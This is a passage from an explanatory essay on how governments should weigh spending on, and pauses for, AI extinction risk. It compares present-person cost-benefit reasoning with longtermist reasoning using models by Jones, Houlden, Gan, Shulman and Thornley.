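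Shulman and Thornley suggest that under such a policy, the government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a tiny existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents never have contact with the outside world. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending that does little to reduce existential risk, such as pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive present people of new medicines. They think a government that tried this would lose most of its support, and that forcing it on people would be wrong anyway.

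"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that longtermists should publicly commit to a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, even after governments have funded everything it recommends. People who fear that longtermists would use state power to impose burdens on them may shut longtermists out altogether, which would be worse for both present and future people.

Ord agreed that proposals must be politically feasible, but had three objections:

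- **Elected leaders may lead.** Voters choose representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests. People admire leaders who saw a moral problem before the public did, as in the ending of slavery, so there is nothing undemocratic about appealing to future generations.
- **Longtermism can have limits.** Someone can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there is a limit to the sacrifices a government may impose.
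- **The extreme policy is a straw man.** Ord's own long-term target for the world's spending on existential risk is perhaps 1% of its output.

Thornley replied that he and Shulman object to governments spending far more than citizens would willingly pay, both as a multiple of that amount and in absolute terms, but not to arguing on behalf of future people. He also thought that the more moderate arguments for longtermism set no limit on how much a government should spend.

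The example supports Ord on the size of the burden. Using the superforecasters' risk estimate, the strong longtermist budget is $240 billion larger than the cost-benefit budget over ten years, or about $73 per American per year. Voters might refuse to pay that, but the government could fund it without abolishing pensions. Shulman and Thornley's objection becomes much stronger if the government keeps buying more expensive risk reductions after the good opportunities run out.

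### Paying for the future voluntarily

Shulman and Thornley propose that governments base funding for refuges on citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to be willing to pay more.

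Governments have done something similar before. In assessing rules on disabled access, the US Justice Department noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who do not use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies on average. A US court rejected a method of valuing environmental damage because it left out the value people get from knowing that wilderness exists.

One objection is that counting the benefits people want for others, but not the costs those others will pay, exaggerates the case for spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for today's refuges. Another objection is that charities should do this work. Shulman and Thornley reply that many people would contribute only if they knew others were contributing too, and a government can guarantee that.

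The $5 is an assumption. The best evidence for public interest is a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The survey measured opinions, and people may not pay for everything they approve of.

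The method can also calculate what each citizen would pay to cover the costs that exceed the benefits to living people. At the superforecasters' risk estimate, removing a fourth tenth of the risk costs $80 billion and is worth $48 billion to living Americans. The $32 billion shortfall comes to about $10 per American per year for a decade. Removing a fifth tenth would require another $34 per American per year. A government could ask citizens whether they want to pay these amounts, rather than decide for them how much future people matter.

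### When low risk favours speed

The discussion so far covers only spending that doesn't change when AI arrives. If a safety measure would also slow AI down, then on the present-person view the benefits lost by waiting can outweigh the added safety when the risk is low.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2024, asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Using advanced AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that it immediately kills everyone. People should use the AI if that chance is below a cut-off:

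**cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)**

The cut-off depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life in the model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. A year of life today is therefore worth six years of consumption, and the value never exceeds 7, however rich people become. Adding up all future years at a total discount rate of 2% a year gives 325 without AI and 342 with it, so the cut-off is 4.9%.

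| γ | Risk worth accepting for 10% growth | Risk worth accepting for infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Great wealth can justify enormous risks if γ is close to 1, because the value of wealth then has almost no ceiling. At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent. Jones finds the results near 1 unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher γ.

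The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every cut-off in the table, so using the AI is worth the risk in the model. The experts' 3% is acceptable when γ is 2 but not when it is 3. Jones's assumption of 10% growth is deliberately favorable to AI. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the cut-off at γ = 2 would fall to 1.5%, which is still about four times the superforecasters' figure.

Jones's baseline gives some weight to people not yet born. If births run at 1% a year, leaving them out raises the 4.9% cut-off to 5.5%. Giving future generations more weight lowers the cut-off, which drops below 0.38% when the total discount rate is under about 0.07% a year. A rate of 0.07% is like expecting the future to last about 1,400 years. Someone who counts only people alive today can therefore accept the same forecast as a longtermist but disagree about whether to go ahead.

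In practice, the choice is more often whether to delay AI than whether to use it at all. The table applies the model, with γ = 2, to a one-year pause that delays both the growth and the danger.

| Who counts | Extinction risk without the pause | Share of the risk a one-year pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 0.38% | 69% |
| Present people only | 3% | 6% |
| Future people too, at a 0.07% discount rate | 0.38% | 2% |

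Someone who counts only present people could therefore use the same 0.38% estimate to support AI safety research and oppose a pause. A longtermist might support both.

The results also depend on how much growth there would be without AI. In a simpler model by Jones, AI carries a yearly risk for as long as people use it, and growth stops when they switch it off. At a 1% yearly risk, the best plan is to use it for 4.5 years if γ is 2 and for 40 years if γ is 1. At 2%, the best plan is never to start. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden 2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper, adds 2% growth without AI. This shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one of the most affected cases.

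Houlden also modeled a six-month pause that lowers a 1% yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause made people worse off in most cases. It helped only when γ was low, and even then only if the discount rate was also low or the pause removed a tenth of the risk. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause. Under the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

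If AI also halved death rates, Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth would rise to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when γ is 3. Bostrom assumes much longer lives and finds that when the initial risk is low, it is best to launch as soon as possible unless safety work is progressing exceptionally fast. He has said he would not defend the present-person stance as the correct one, all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

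These models leave out things that favour caution. Jones notes that safety work could lower the risk while people wait, and that many people feel extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths. The people who make the decision may also value the risk differently from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

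### MacAskill's warning

In his comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill called any agreement between the two views "a very fragile state of affairs" that could change as more money reaches the field or as evidence changes. He gave three examples of what could go wrong if longtermists recruit people only by warning them that AI might soon kill them:

- AI does what its developers intend, but someone uses it to fix bad values in place permanently. MacAskill thinks that a large share of the future's expected value could be lost this way, although it might kill nobody.
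- People learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the risk is small compared with the benefits, and campaign to speed it up.
- AI progress slows and the near-term risk no longer looks high. The recruits move on to other things, and the people who warned them lose credibility.

Jones's model describes the reasoning in the second example. The third has not happened, since forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. But AI safety now has much more money, so a donor who counts only present people has to ask whether another dollar there still does more good than a dollar spent on malaria nets.

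MacAskill's remedy is to promote goals rather than means. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which means more animals suffer. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s ended up opposing one of the best sources of clean energy. He fears that people who support AI safety without sharing the goal behind it could make similar mistakes. He still thinks a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

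Alexander would still lead with the danger to people alive now, because it is easier to accept than claims about the year 30,000. He agrees that longtermists sometimes have different priorities. They may be more willing to fund projects that raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, or that slowly improve a society's values, since those gains build up over centuries.

### What both views can fund

Favouring measures that also prevent smaller AI disasters makes sense on both views, even if they otherwise disagree. Shulman and Thornley defend their pandemic measures similarly, on the grounds that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, so nobody has to forecast an unprecedented event. AI has no such record, but the same arithmetic applies. If an AI disaster could cost the United States as much as Covid-19, a programme costing $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the annual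 chance of that disaster by 1 in 16,000.

Safeguards that stop AI agents from breaking into computer systems, or stop people from using AI to design pathogens, are good candidates for funding. They may prevent harm soon, and frequent small failures let people learn whether the safeguards work. Some would not help against an extinction-level threat, so a longtermist has reason to check this before funding them.

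Another is to pay for better estimates. A government that uses the earlier weighted average of 1.34%, with 90% of the weight on the superforecasters' figure, would spend the full $310 billion in the example. If it learned that the superforecasters' lower figure was right, it would spend $240 billion less and give up benefits worth only $96 billion. Knowing the answer before spending the money would therefore be worth about $130 billion on average. No study could settle the question completely, but even a small part of $130 billion would pay for a great deal of research.

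The longtermist government would spend the $310 billion at either figure, so it gains little from a better baseline and more from learning which safety work is effective. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a limit and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. In its scenario, an AI company must halve the danger about six times to meet the limit. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan estimates, each halving takes 2.9 months.

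The regulator doesn't know how productive the research will be, so it has to plan for the worst case it can't rule out. At the lowest productivity for which Gan's plan can keep both promises, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knows the research is as productive as Gan estimates, a plan of this type can limit the loss to 4.1%. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so these figures don't carry over to a low-risk world. Better evidence would still reduce what customers give up for safety there.

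Budgets can also rise or fall as evidence arrives. In the spending example, the first tenth of the risk is worth removing when the extinction risk for the decade is above 0.011%. The next four tenths become worth removing at 0.021%, 0.043%, 0.085% and 0.17%. A government could publish this schedule in advance and pay for the first three tenths at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.051%. It would then spend more if forecasts or dangerous incidents raised the estimate, and less if AI turned out to be safer than people feared.

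Waiting for evidence is risky because research takes years, and money spent after a warning may come too late. A longtermist would therefore release money on weaker evidence. Both sides could agree to train researchers and build testing facilities early, since a larger programme would need them.

### Saying which argument a proposal uses

People who ask for money should say whether their case rests on present people or on future generations. Shulman and Thornley warn against mixing the two by counting future lives in the benefits and then judging the result by a government's usual threshold. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers extinction risk by one in 10 million. If we count 100 trillion future people, it saves an expected 10 million lives at $100 each, far below the official US threshold of $14.1 million per life. But that threshold covers only Americans' own safety, and the programme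 saves an expected 33 American lives at about $30 million each, so it fails the test.

A clear proposal would give the figures for each step of the present-person test and state how much of the budget passes. For the rest, it would give the multiplier or the price per citizen. In the spending example, it could read: "At a 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100, benefits to living Americans justify $70 billion of this $150 billion programme. The remaining $80 billion is justified only if citizens would also pay about $10 a year each to protect future generations."

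Advocates can use more than one argument and still be honest. Ord thinks appeals to future generations can move voters and politicians who find cost-benefit analysis dull or off-putting. Thornley accepts such appeals as long as they support measures that citizens would willingly pay for. Alexander says philosophers whose real motive is the long-term future should say so.

The same rule applies to people who want AI to arrive sooner. Anyone who cites a calculation showing that a pause would do more harm than good should say if it counts only present people. One reader of Bostrom's paper expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration, even though it endorses no particular policy.
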